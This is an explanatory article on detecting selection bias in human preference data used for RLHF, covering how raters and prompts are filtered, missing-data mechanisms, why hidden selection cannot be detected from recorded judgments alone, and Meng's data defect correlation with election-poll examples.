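# Detecting Unknown Selection Bias in Human Preference Data

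## How human preference data are collected and where selection enters

Human preference data are records of which of two AI model responses people judged better. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these data to train their models to give responses people prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). But only some people give these judgments, and only some of users' prompts receive them. If the missing judgments differ from the recorded ones, developers train the model on a skewed sample and may not be able to tell from the data.

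Survey researchers know this problem well, because many of the people they contact never answer. In *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue that labeling data for AI resembles answering a survey, and that RLHF may be especially exposed because its judgments are matters of opinion. Most of the statistical tools for the problem come from survey research, and few have been tried on AI feedback.

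### From comparisons to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual pipeline. Developers take a model already trained on a large body of text and fine-tune it on example responses people wrote. They then collect comparisons, in which a rater sees two model responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A rater is anyone whose judgment enters the data, whether a paid worker or an ordinary user. Developers use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its responses score higher, with a penalty for straying too far from where it started. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, train on the same comparisons without a separate reward model.

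The step from choices to scores usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of responses A and B to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The gap is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37) = 0.73, so A should win about 73 of 100 judgments. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result, since only the gap matters. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For a single pair with many judgments, the best-fitting gap is ln(w / (1 − w)), where the win rate w is the share of judgments that A wins.

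A skewed sample distorts the scores at this stage. Suppose that 73 of 100 recorded judgments favor response A over response B, but that the people the developer cares about would split evenly. The two responses should get equal scores. Training instead scores A higher by about 1, which fits the recorded data perfectly, and reinforcement learning then pushes the language model toward responses like A.

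Most pairs of responses receive few judgments. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had raters rank four to nine responses at a time for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. A ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons, but most comparisons came from a single rater. A response's score therefore depends on judgments about similar responses, and a skew in who judged one kind of response can carry over to responses that nobody judged.

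### Losses on the side of people

Suppose a retired nurse in Manila would, if asked, prefer the more cautious of two answers to a question about combining two medicines. Her judgment reaches the training data only if she gets through one series of stages and the question gets through another.

The target population is the people and prompts whose judgments the developer means the data to represent. For a person in that population to contribute, the developer must be able to reach her and must invite her, and she must accept. Matthew Salganik's textbook *Bit by Bit*, in *3.3.1 Representation*, describes a case in which these early stages went badly wrong. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* mailed ballots for the US presidential election to 10 million people, whose names came mostly from telephone directories and car registrations. About 2.4 million ballots came back, and they pointed to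 a victory for Alf Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt won in a landslide. People with telephones and cars were wealthier than other voters and leaned toward Landon, and among those who received a ballot, Landon's supporters were more likely to return it. The large sample did not correct these errors. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about alignment data, where collecting more data reduces the chance error of random sampling but not these other errors.

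Preference data often come from workers on a vendor's list, which limits who can be selected, as a telephone directory does in a phone survey. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. A nurse who had never signed up with either could not have been selected.

Candidates who do sign up face a screening test. According to Ouyang and colleagues, OpenAI chose raters partly by how often they agreed with the researchers when flagging sensitive text and ranking responses, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. Such a test rejects people partly because of the preferences they express. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors without screening them, and this group preferred InstructGPT's responses to those of the older GPT-3 about as often as the screened raters did. This is decent evidence that screening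 had little effect on that result, but it doesn't tell us about people outside the vendors' lists.

The data also depend on which raters stay, since some quit and developers remove others. Buyers may discard finished work too. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, describes a typical six-week vendor contract in which the buyer expects to throw out more of the early batches than the later ones because of quality problems.

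### Losses on the side of prompts

The question about medicines can enter the data only if somebody types it into a system whose logs the developer may use for training. OpenAI took InstructGPT's customer prompts from the Playground, a web page for trying out its models, and excluded prompts from customers' finished products. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that had begun with its own employees. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes such collection as often opportunistic, meaning that developers use whatever prompts users happen to write.

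Next, the developer draws a sample from the logs. *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019), which adapts the survey framework to online platforms, distinguishes sampling users from sampling the traces they leave. Prompts are traces, so in a simple random sample of prompts, one person who wrote 200 counts as much as 200 people who wrote one each. OpenAI capped each user at 200 prompts and removed near-duplicates, which limits the influence of heavy users but does not give every user equal weight.

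OpenAI then filtered out training prompts that contained personally identifiable information. This protects privacy, but it would also remove the medicine question if its writer had given a name and date of birth. Responses to the remaining prompts normally come from the developer's current models, so raters don't get to compare answers that none of those models produce. Finally, raters may skip items. OpenAI told its raters to skip prompts whose purpose was very unclear and, generally, prompts for which they lacked the expertise, which could easily include a question about drug interactions.

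Small differences at each stage multiply. If 80% of programmers pass each of four stages and 60% of other people do, then 41% of programmers get through and 13% of the others, a ratio of more than three to one. (These rates are made up.)

Outsiders can seldom trace such losses. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and the methods behind them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reports that the datasets researchers can study do not reliably include rater identifiers and often lack logs of which tasks went to whom. InstructGPT is old but still unusually well documented.

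### Bias for whom, and in what

Selection bias is the difference between a quantity's value in the recorded judgments and its value in the target population, when that difference comes from which judgments were recorded. Eckman and colleagues say it arises when the people more likely to take part are also more likely to give a certain label. Their survey example is a health insurance poll that researchers hand out in doctors' waiting rooms. Insured people are more likely to be there, so the poll overstates coverage.

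Whether a dataset has selection bias depends on the target population. Suppose 40% of adults use a chatbot, and 70% of these users prefer response A to response B, compared with 40% of other adults. The developer draws a random sample of users, all of whom answer, and records a win rate of about 70% for response A. This estimate has no selection bias if the target population is current users. Among all adults, however, the true win rate is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 40% = 52%, so the same estimate is about 18 points too high.

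Whether selection matters also depends on what the developer wants to estimate. The data are enough to tell which response most adults prefer, since A wins either way. But the estimated gap between the scores is far off, because the Bradley-Terry formula gives 0.85 for a win rate of 70% and 0.08 for one of 52%.

The choice of population is partly a moral question, and developers often leave it open. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or hold some authority over the model's behavior as representatives of the public. Screening raters for agreement with researchers makes sense in the first role but would undermine the third, which calls for a random or representative group. The nurse's absence therefore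 matters to a developer who claims to speak for the public, but not to one who wants copies of its own staff's judgment. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned their model to a specific group, without claiming that it was the right one.

### Three kinds of missing data

Once the target is fixed, selection bias depends on why judgments are missing. Y denotes the judgment (A or B), X denotes the measured traits of the rater and the prompt, and R = 1 if the judgment is recorded.

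Data are missing completely at random if P(R = 1 | Y, X) is the same for every Y and X. For example, a server fault that deletes a random tenth of all judgments would shrink the dataset but leave the expected win rate unchanged.

Data are missing at random if P(R = 1 | Y, X) depends on X alone. The name misleads many people, because the recorded and missing judgments may differ greatly overall, as long as they do not differ among raters and prompts with the same measured traits. Suppose programmers are more likely than other people to finish a task, and also like response A more. The judgments are still missing at random if the developer knows who is a programmer and if, within each group, those who finish have the same preferences as those who do not.

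Data are missing not at random if R still depends on Y after X is held fixed. For example, among non-programmers, those who dislike response A might find the task tiresome and leave.

Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, show that Donald Rubin's original 1976 definition concerned only the pattern of missing data that actually occurred, while most later authors require the condition to hold for every pattern that could have occurred. The formulas here cover a simple case and follow the later usage.

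The following invented example has 1,000 judgments on one pair, half of them from programmers. In both cases with missing judgments, the record contains 400 judgments from programmers and 100 from others.

| | All judgments | Missing at random | Missing not at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers preferring A | 400 of 500 | 320 of 400 | 320 of 400 |
| Others preferring A | 200 of 500 | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
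| Win rate as recorded | 60% | 72% | 76% |
| Win rate after giving each group half the weight | 60% | 60% | 70% |

Reweighting removes the error completely in the first case but leaves an error of 10 points in the second. The developer can't detect this error from the recorded judgments, because a population in which 60% of the others really do prefer A could have produced the same records. Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014) state in *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?* that nobody can test the missing-at-random assumption from the dataset, because it concerns values that nobody observed.

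Statisticians call the first two kinds ignorable, given a mild technical condition described in *Two-stage maximum likelihood approach for item-level missing data in regression*, and the last nonignorable. "Ignorable" means that an analyst who uses the measured traits properly does not need to model why judgments went missing. Ignorable missingness can still be harmful, as the 72% in the table shows.

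Implicit feedback from users is a clear case of nonignorable selection. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) treat copying a response as a sign of approval that appears only if the user likes the response and is inclined to copy. The log therefore doesn't distinguish a user who liked a response but didn't copy it from one who disliked it. Their correction did well in experiments, but these used ordinary preference datasets with judgments removed by simulation.

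### Careless answers and real disagreement

Selection concerns whose judgments are in the data. Survey researchers distinguish it from measurement error, which concerns whether the recorded answer matches what the person thinks. *Bit by Bit*, in *3.3 The total survey error framework*, notes that good results on one cannot make up for bad results on the other. If 60% of raters prefer A but one rater in five clicks at random, A's measured win rate is 58%. Random clicking always pulls the win rate toward 50%. Other mistakes, such as a habit of picking the longer answer, can move it in either direction, and so can selection.

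Measurement error in preference data may be large. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's choices between texts and found that 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. Some of those choices probably did not express firm preferences.

Disagreement is different again, since it need not involve any error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too long. If 60% of the target population prefer A, a 60% win rate for A is correct, and the data should reflect the 40% who disagree. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but this figure doesn't show how much of the disagreement came from carelessness and how much from differences in taste. Giving raters the same comparison twice would help distinguish the two, because careless raters would contradict themselves more often than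 raters with settled tastes. It would not add the preferences of people missing from the original group of raters.

In practice the categories overlap. An undecided rater adds measurement error if forced to choose and a missing judgment if allowed to skip. Cleaning the data can also blur the distinction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent raters from their data and found that the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They interpret this as a sign of how much noise is mistaken for preference, and they may well be right. But if inconsistent raters also differ from the rest in what they really find harmful, part of the change is selection bias introduced by removing them.

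## Selection that depends on the judgment itself

Selection can be nonignorable when an unmeasured trait affects both people's judgments and whether they give them, even if nobody decides whether to answer on the basis of the judgment. For instance, busy people may skip the rating buttons and also prefer short answers. If the developer does not know who is busy, short answers will do worse in the recorded judgments than among all users. A small example shows why the developer cannot detect this problem from those judgments alone.

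### Two counts and three unknowns

Suppose users have 1,000 chats with a chatbot and rate 50 of them, 17 with a thumbs-up and 33 with a thumbs-down. The developer wants to know q, the share of all chats that satisfied the user. It also doesn't know s, the share of satisfying chats that users rate, or d, the share of unsatisfying chats that they rate. If ratings match users' real opinions, the expected counts are

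thumbs-up = 1,000 × q × s

thumbs-down = 1,000 × (1 − q) × d.

Two equations cannot determine three unknowns. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) point out in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* that infinitely many combinations produce the same counts. Here are two of them.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying chats (q) | 340 (34%) | 830 (83%) |
| Share of satisfying chats that users rate (s) | 5% | 2.0% |
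| Share of unsatisfying chats that users rate (d) | 5% | 19.4% |
| Expected thumbs-up | 17 | 17 |
| Expected thumbs-down | 33 | 33 |
| Satisfying chats among the 950 unrated | 34% | 86% |

In World 1, the recorded 34% is correct. In World 2, dissatisfied users are about 9.5 times as likely to leave a rating, and the recorded share is 49 points too low. The counts fit both worlds equally well. They are compatible with any q from 1.7% to 96.7%, because only 50 of the 1,000 chats were rated.

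The counts are invented, but the two percentages come from a real deployment. Morandi and Viswanathan take them from Gupta and Morandi (2025), *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization*, a public disclosure of an invention. The 34% is what users' feedback showed. The 83% was estimated using a statistical correction rather than measured directly, so it doesn't establish that the deployment resembled World 2.

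The argument also applies to comparisons, with "prefers response A" in place of "satisfied". Outside researchers often have less information than the developer in the example. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, the datasets they can study typically contain the prompt, the responses and the choice. Without a count of unanswered requests, researchers have only the win rate from which to estimate the three unknowns.

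### More data and better models

Collecting more ratings in the same way would not correct the bias, just as millions of ballots did not correct the *Literary Digest* poll. With 100,000 chats, the expected counts are 1,700 and 3,300 in both worlds. The margin of error around 34% shrinks from about 13 points to about 1.3, so a developer in World 2 becomes more confident in the wrong answer.

In both worlds, each chat has a 1.7% chance of a thumbs-up, a 3.3% chance of a thumbs-down and a 95% chance of no rating. If chats are independent, any set of records is equally probable in both worlds, so no statistical test on those records can tell the worlds apart. Sadinle and Reiter (2019), in *Sequentially additive nonignorable missing data modeling using auxiliary marginal information*, call such pairs observationally equivalent and note that even unlimited sampling would recover only the distribution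 of the observed data.

A more sophisticated model has the same problem. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved, in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, that for any nonignorable model, an ignorable one fits the observed data equally well. To build it, the analyst keeps everything the first model implies about the recorded answers and replaces its predictions of the missing answers with those that ignorable selection would imply. The fit stays the same because only the predictions of missing answers change.

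Analysts can test ignorable selection against one particular nonignorable model, but the result is informative only if that model is right. *Diagnosing and Handling Common Violations of Missing at Random* describes tests of a condition stricter than missing at random. Failing such a test is a good practical reason to doubt that selection is ignorable, but data that pass may still have nonignorable selection.

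A survey in Slovenia shows how much an estimate can depend on the choice of model. A month before the country's plebiscite on independence from Yugoslavia, the government asked people whether they favored independence and whether they would vote, and many answered "don't know" to one or both questions. Staying home would count as a no, so the quantity to estimate was the share who favored independence and would vote. Molenberghs and colleagues report that nine models of the missing answers gave estimates from 74.1% to 89.2%. Some of these models fit the recorded answers perfectly but filled in the missing ones very differently from one another.

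The plebiscite result was 88.5%. Two earlier estimates that assumed ignorable selection were 89.2% and 88.3%, while a nonignorable model gave 78.2%. A bad model of nonignorable selection can therefore produce a larger error than assuming selection is ignorable, so allowing for nonignorable selection is not automatically safer. However, nobody could tell which estimates were accurate until the plebiscite was held.

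### Whether enough measured traits solve the problem

Measuring more variables could make selection ignorable. Busyness, for example, causes trouble only because nobody recorded it. The Slovenian survey gives this some support. The estimate that used an additional question, about secession, was 88.3%, which was closer to the result than the 89.2% estimated without it. But with about 2,000 respondents, a difference that small could easily be luck.

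The objection is most convincing when the developer controls selection. Suppose it draws prompts from its logs by a recorded rule, such as taking twice as many coding prompts as others, and raters judge every prompt they receive. Whether a prompt gets judged then depends only on its recorded topic, and the developer knows this because it made the rule. In *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) rank language models on the assumption that judgments are missing at random given the prompt. This assumption is reasonable if researchers choose which pairs to label, as they do in one part of the method. It is much less reasonable if people choose whether to vote, because someone infuriated by response A may be more likely to vote than someone who mildly prefers it, even on the same prompt.

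The closest tested parallel to such volunteers is people who rate songs. In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) analyzed data from 5,400 users of Yahoo's internet radio service, who described their rating habits and then rated ten songs picked at random. About 94% said they very often rate songs they love, compared with 78% for songs they hate and 37% for songs they feel neutral about. Some 65% said their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it. The users gave four or five stars many times less often to the random songs than to the songs they had rated during normal use.

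Marlin and colleagues acknowledge that this gap does not prove that selection was nonignorable. Listeners could influence which songs the service played, and a richer model of their tastes might account for the difference. Marlin and colleagues still consider the evidence compelling when combined with what listeners said about their own habits. It is hard to think of a trait the service could have recorded that would stand in for a listener's reaction to a song.

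Sorting by more traits also cannot show that selection has become ignorable. If the developer sorts the 1,000 chats by topic, language and length, each group has its own q, s and d, but still only two counts from which to estimate them. Morandi and Viswanathan simulated thumbs ratings in which dissatisfied users within a topic responded more often. The model that reweighted by topic reduced the error from 36 points to 26, but it predicted the recorded ratings about as well as a model with an error of only 8 points.

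They suggest checking whether the estimate moves as the analyst divides the topics more finely. If it does, selection within the coarser topics is probably not ignorable. If it doesn't, dissatisfied users may still be overrepresented to the same degree in every subtopic. Traits that predict the judgment very well would leave less room for hidden selection, but the developer can test those predictions only on the judgments it has.

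### Information that can break the tie

Any solution has to add something that the recorded judgments do not contain. The most direct solution is to collect some of the missing judgments. In the example, the developer could pick 100 of the 950 unrated chats at random and ask those users whether they were satisfied. If all of them answer, about 34 will say yes in World 1 and about 86 in World 2, so even this small sample is easily enough to tell the two worlds apart.

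Levis, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) work out the theory for medical records in *Double Sampling for Informatively Missing Data*. Their motivating case is a study of weight after bariatric surgery, in which many patients had left their health plan and researchers telephoned some of them for the missing information. The method assumes that every kind of missing person has some chance of being reached and that, among missing people with the same measured traits, who is reached does not depend on the answer. In return, the analyst needs no assumption about the original selection and can test whether it was ignorable. The second assumption can easily fail. If only 40 of the 100 users reply, and they are mostly the annoyed ones, the developer has the same selection problem in a smaller sample.

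Another option is to use a benchmark, a trustworthy figure for the target population from outside the preference data. If a good independent survey found that 83% of chats satisfy users, the developer could calculate the response rates as 17/830 for satisfying chats and 33/170 for the rest. Sadinle and Reiter advise that the benchmark should cover the same period and population, define the variable in the same way and have no serious bias. A survey that asked whether people like the chatbot in general would not qualify.

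A benchmark for the whole population also leaves the subgroups partly open. For a single judgment Y and measured traits X, the model that Sadinle and Reiter build on assumes

λ(P(judgment missing | X, Y)) = α(X) + β(Y),

where λ is a fixed transformation such as the log odds, α is the effect of the traits and β the effect of the judgment. If β is zero, selection is ignorable, so the analyst can let the data and the benchmark decide how far it departs from that. But the formula has no term for the traits and the judgment acting together. It assumes that dissatisfaction shifts the log odds of answering by the same amount for programmers as for everyone else, and a single overall benchmark can't test this.

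Randomized recruitment can reveal selection that is related to the judgment. For example, a platform can offer a random half of its users a larger reward for rating. If the larger reward changes both how many people respond and what share of them are satisfied, selection is related to the judgment, assuming the reward does not change anyone's opinion. This method reveals little about people who would not respond for any reward.

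The remaining option is to assume something about the form of selection, which requires no new data. *Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models* (2022) describes one family of such assumptions, in which the analyst specifies which variables are independent of which others. *Identifiability of Normal and Normal Mixture Models With Nonignorable Missing Data* (2015) uses assumptions about shape instead. It proves that recorded data can be enough if the outcome follows a bell curve in the population and the chance that it is missing only rises, or only falls, as the outcome increases. Roughly, selection distorts the curve, and the analyst infers the selection from the distortion. If the population's curve was already lopsided, the analyst will mistake that for selection. A thumbs rating has only two values and therefore no curve to distort, so Morandi and Viswanathan instead assume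 a plausible range for the response rates.

*Towards a Holistic Understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification* (Qiu, Kovačević and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for when assumptions are strong enough to identify a causal effect. Any two populations that the assumptions allow, and that have different effects, must also differ in the data that remain after selection. The same reasoning applies to the two worlds. Assuming that s equals d rules out World 2 and leaves 34% as the only answer. If we assume only that dissatisfied users are between 1 and 10 times as likely to respond as satisfied users, the answer could be anything from 34% to 84%.

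### Three meanings of "unknown"

The choice among these tools depends on what the developer means by an unknown bias. Sometimes the bias involves a trait that the developer has recorded but nobody has checked. For example, the logs may show the language of every chat, but no one has compared the rated chats with the rest. That comparison would expose the skew in language, and reweighting would correct for it. The developer needs only its own records for this check, but finding no skew in them is little evidence about unrecorded traits. *A simulation study of diagnostics for bias in non-probability samples* (Boonstra, Little and colleagues, 2019) reports that an earlier study found no suitable diagnostic among the standard ones for selection bias, many of which are based on measured traits.

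In other cases, someone suspects that a trait missing from the records, such as busyness, may affect who rates. The developer can start measuring that trait in both people who rate and people who don't. It can also run a sensitivity analysis, which varies the assumed strength of the selection and measures how much the conclusion changes.

The hardest case is a skew that nobody has thought of. For example, some employers' security software might hide the rating buttons, and their staff might be unusually demanding users. A developer unaware of this would not think to measure it or ask about it. Following up a random sample of unrated chats by email could still reveal the skew, as could a benchmark for satisfaction itself, because neither requires knowing the cause. A larger reward for rating would not reveal it, since these users have no button to press. A sensitivity analysis based on the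 ratio of d to s covers every cause, including this one. But the developer has to decide how large a ratio to allow, and would have no reason to allow for a cause it had never considered.

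## How far hidden selection can move a result

A developer who suspects hidden selection needs to know how strong it would have to be to change a conclusion. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Xiao-Li Meng (2018) splits the error of any sample average into three factors, one of which measures selection. His formula implies that selection too weak to notice can cancel almost all the benefit of a very large sample.

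### The three factors

Suppose the target population contains N people, each of whom would judge the same pair of responses once. As before, Y is a person's judgment, now coded as 1 for response A and 0 for B, and R is 1 if the data include the judgment and 0 if they don't. E is the average over all N people, so E(Y) is A's true win rate and E(R) = f is the fraction of people in the data.

The product RY equals 1 only for people who are in the data and prefer A, so the recorded win rate is E(RY) / E(R). Its error is

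E(RY) / E(R) − E(Y) = [E(RY) − E(R)E(Y)] / E(R).

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of R and Y, which equals ρ × σ_R × σ_Y. Here ρ is the correlation between being in the data and preferring A, and σ_R and σ_Y are the standard deviations. Since R is always 0 or 1, σ_R = √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by E(R) = f gives Meng's identity:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ_Y.

If the true win rate is p, then σ_Y = √(p(1 − p)), which stays between 0.46 and 0.5 for any p from 30% to 70%. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. The identity is algebraic, so it holds however people got into the data, but it assumes their recorded judgments are accurate.

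The earlier example of 1,000 chats works as a check, with chats in place of people and satisfaction in place of preferring A. In World 2, E(RY) is 0.017 and E(R)E(Y) is 0.05 × 0.83 = 0.0415. The covariance is therefore −0.0245, and dividing it by 0.05 gives −0.49, the error of 49 points. The correlation ρ is about −0.30 in World 2 and zero in World 1. The records are the same in both worlds, so nobody can calculate ρ from them without outside knowledge of the true win rate.

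In a simple random sample, ρ is zero on average and its typical size is about 1/√N, or roughly 0.00003 for a population of a billion. A correlation this small offsets the second factor, so pollsters who sample at random can ignore the size of the population. When people choose whether to answer, ρ need not be that small.

Reweighting changes two of the factors. In Meng's version of the identity for weighted averages, ρ becomes the correlation that remains after weighting, and the second factor becomes √((1 − f + C²) / f), where C is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. In the earlier table of programmers and others, reweighting reduced the error from 16 points to 10 when judgments were missing not at random. The correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.14, but the second factor rose from 1 to 1.46.

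### The 2016 election

Election results show the true vote shares, so Meng could calculate ρ for each candidate's supporters in the 2016 US presidential race. He used the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large online survey that drew most of its respondents from the polling company YouGov's panel. Meng's *Big Data and Small Surveys* gives an average ρ across the states of −0.0045 for Donald Trump's supporters and −0.0002 for Hillary Clinton's. Trump's voters were slightly underrepresented, while the figure for Clinton's was indistinguishable from zero.

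Meng then asked what a correlation of −0.005 would do to all the election polls combined. By his rough guess, they had reached up to 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. He measured the damage by the effective sample size, which is the number of randomly drawn respondents who would give the same expected squared error. A random sample of m people from a large population has an expected squared error of σ_Y² / m. Setting this equal to the square of the error in the identity gives

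effective sample size ≈ f / ((1 − f) × ρ²) = 0.01 / (0.99 × 0.000025) ≈ 404.

The 2.3 million responses would give an estimate of Trump's share about as accurate as one from 400 randomly drawn respondents. The estimate would be off by about 2.5 points, but an analyst who treated the respondents as a random sample would report a margin of error below 0.1 points.

The selection behind this loss is modest. In a tied race, about 0.95% of Trump's supporters would have answered a poll, compared with 1.05% of other voters. Meng notes that this gap, though only a tenth of a percentage point, is not small relative to a response rate of 1%.

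The figure of 400 is an illustration, not a measurement of how good the polls were, because it applies the correlation from one survey's unweighted answers to every poll, whereas pollsters normally weight their data. But the pattern has appeared again. In *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, Chooi (2026) analyzed 60,000 respondents to the 2024 edition of the same survey and found a correlation of −0.0030 for Trump after adjusting for turnout. The correlation remained even though YouGov had already matched the respondents to the adult population on traits such as gender and race. Before further weighting, the state samples, which ranged from 85 to 4,222 people, each estimated Trump's share only as accurately as 12 to 22 random respondents would have.

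### A billion users and 10,000 raters

Preference data usually cover a much smaller fraction of their target population than election polls do. In an invented example, a chatbot has a billion users, 10,000 of them judge the same pair of responses, and 60% of these prefer response A. The fraction in the data is 0.00001, which makes the second factor about 316. If ρ is 0.0005, the error is

0.0005 × 316 × 0.5 ≈ 0.08.

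The true win rate is then about 52%, and the effective sample size is 0.00001 / 0.0005² = 40. The developer could have done about as well by asking 40 users picked at random, provided all of them answered.

When so few people are in the data, ρ can't be large. It would be about 0.003 even if only people who preferred A ever answered, so a correlation of 0.0005 is not negligible. The response ratio is much easier to interpret. The 6,000 raters who prefer A come from about 520 million users who share that preference, or 11.5 per million. The 4,000 who prefer B come from about 480 million, or 8.3 per million. People who prefer A are therefore about 1.4 times as likely to be in the data as people who prefer B.

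A ratio of about 1.4 is not extreme. It would arise if people who prefer A were 9% more likely than others to get through each of four stages of recruitment. By comparison, dissatisfied users in World 2 of the chat example were 9.5 times as likely to respond as satisfied ones.

A ratio of 1.4 can also change which response wins. Selection multiplies the odds of A in the data by the ratio, so if between 42% and 50% of users prefer A, it would appear to have majority support.

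### Whether the bias grows with the population

If ρ and the number of raters stay fixed while the population grows, the error grows. Meng's "law of large populations" states that, among studies with the same ρ, the error relative to that of a random sample of equal size grows with the square root of N. *Survey Statistics* (2025), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, reports that the political scientist Michael Bailey wants polling theory rebuilt around Meng's identity.

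Roderick Little, another statistician, objected in a reply to Bailey that ρ is not a universal constant. Ricottone, in *The “Law of Large Populations” Does Not Herald a Paradigm Shift*, summarizes the argument: all else equal, ρ must vary with the size of the population for the identity to hold. Little prefers to write the error as

error = (1 − f) × (average among people in the data − average among everyone else).

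When f is small, this is just the difference between the two groups, and the size of the population hardly matters.

The response ratio makes the objection concrete. Let k be the response ratio in favor of A, meaning how many times likelier a person who prefers A is to be in the data than one who prefers B. The recorded win rate is then

kp / (kp + 1 − p),

which contains neither N nor f. Combining this with Meng's identity gives

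ρ = √(f / (1 − f)) × √(p(1 − p)) × (k − 1) / (1 + p(k − 1)).

So if k is fixed, ρ shrinks roughly with the square root of f, and this exactly cancels the growth of the second factor. The table compares the two assumptions for 10,000 raters and a true win rate of 52%.

| Population | Error if ρ stays at 0.0005 | Error if k stays at 1.4 | ρ if k stays at 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.8 points | 8 points | 0.005 |
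| 100 million | 2.5 points | 8 points | 0.0016 |
| 1 billion | 8 points | 8 points | 0.0005 |

A fixed response ratio is usually the more plausible assumption, because whether someone clicks a rating button has little to do with how many other people use the chatbot. Growth can still make the bias worse if it changes who the users are. For example, if a chatbot spreads from programmers to the general public but the raters are still programmers, the response ratio will change.

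The election data are consistent with both Meng's law and a fixed response ratio. Chooi found that errors in estimates of Trump's support, relative to those expected from random samples, grew roughly with the square root of a state's number of voters, as Meng's law predicts. But the survey reached a similar fraction of voters in every state, so larger states also had larger samples. With a fixed response ratio, the bias would have stayed constant while the expected random error shrank, producing the same pattern.

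Most of Meng's warning still holds despite Little's objection. Meng summarizes the "big data paradox" as "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." With a response ratio of 1.4 in favor of A, the bias stays at 8 points however many raters the developer adds, while the margin of error shrinks around the wrong figure, as in the chat example. Meng calculates that the usual 95% confidence intervals still contain the truth more than half the time if the bias is under two standard errors, but almost never if it exceeds five. In this example, the bias reaches two standard errors at about 150 raters and five at about 1,000.

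Another post on Gelman's blog, *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), traces the paradox to error bars that include only sampling error. Developers should report a range wide enough to allow for plausible selection bias, but they don't need to collect less data.

Very high coverage helps. Meng compares a dataset covering 80% of a population with a 1% random survey that 60% of those sampled answer. The dataset would be more accurate unless the correlation between being included and the value being measured was more than about 26 times as large in the dataset as in the survey. Ratings from a few percent of users fall far short of that coverage.

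The effective sample size also depends on the question. Reinhart and Tibshirani make this point in *Big data, big problems* (2021), defending their own survey, one of two large vaccine surveys that critics had faulted using Meng's measure. Data that estimate an average badly may still track trends or rank places well, because a constant bias largely cancels out of comparisons. Likewise, if the response ratio always favored the more cautious response in a pair by a factor of 1.4, the developer could still correctly rank the pairs by how strongly users preferred caution. The ranking would fail if the ratio differed from pair to pair.

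Reinhart and Tibshirani also object that the measure doesn't allow for wrong answers. If 60% of raters choose A and a benchmark puts the true figure at 52%, the whole gap will count as selection in the calculated ρ, even if some of it came from careless or pressured raters. As a possible example, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* hypothesizes that prolonged stress shifts what raters prefer, and that these shifts don't average out if they persist and go in the same direction. The paper has no data on how large the effect is.

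### Why response rates predict bias poorly

The error in a recorded win rate depends on how much the response rate differs between people with opposite judgments. The overall response rate and the population size do not appear in the formula. Suppose 80% of users who prefer A answer a survey, compared with 57% of those who prefer B. The overall response rate is 69%, which is very good, but a true win rate of 52% will still appear as 60%. If only 1% of users answer another survey, but those who prefer A are 1.05 times as likely to answer as those who prefer B, the error is about 1 point.

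Evidence from surveys broadly fits this reasoning. *Against All Odds* (Jabkowski, Kohler and Kołczyńska, 2025) reports that Robert Groves in 2006, and Groves and Emilia Peytcheva in 2008, combined the results of many studies and found that response rates were not a good indicator of nonresponse bias. A large group of survey methodologists reached the same view in *Issues Facing the Field* (2008), and noted that their profession had taught the public to treat response rates as a sign of quality.

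However, Jabkowski and colleagues also cite a 2018 meta-analysis of 69 papers that found less bias at higher response rates. One possible reason is that the response rate limits how large the bias can be. If the population is evenly split between A and B and 90% of people answer, the recorded win rate for A cannot exceed 56%, even if everyone missing prefers B. If 5% answer, it could be anything from 0% to 100%. A low response rate therefore allows a large bias but doesn't make one inevitable.

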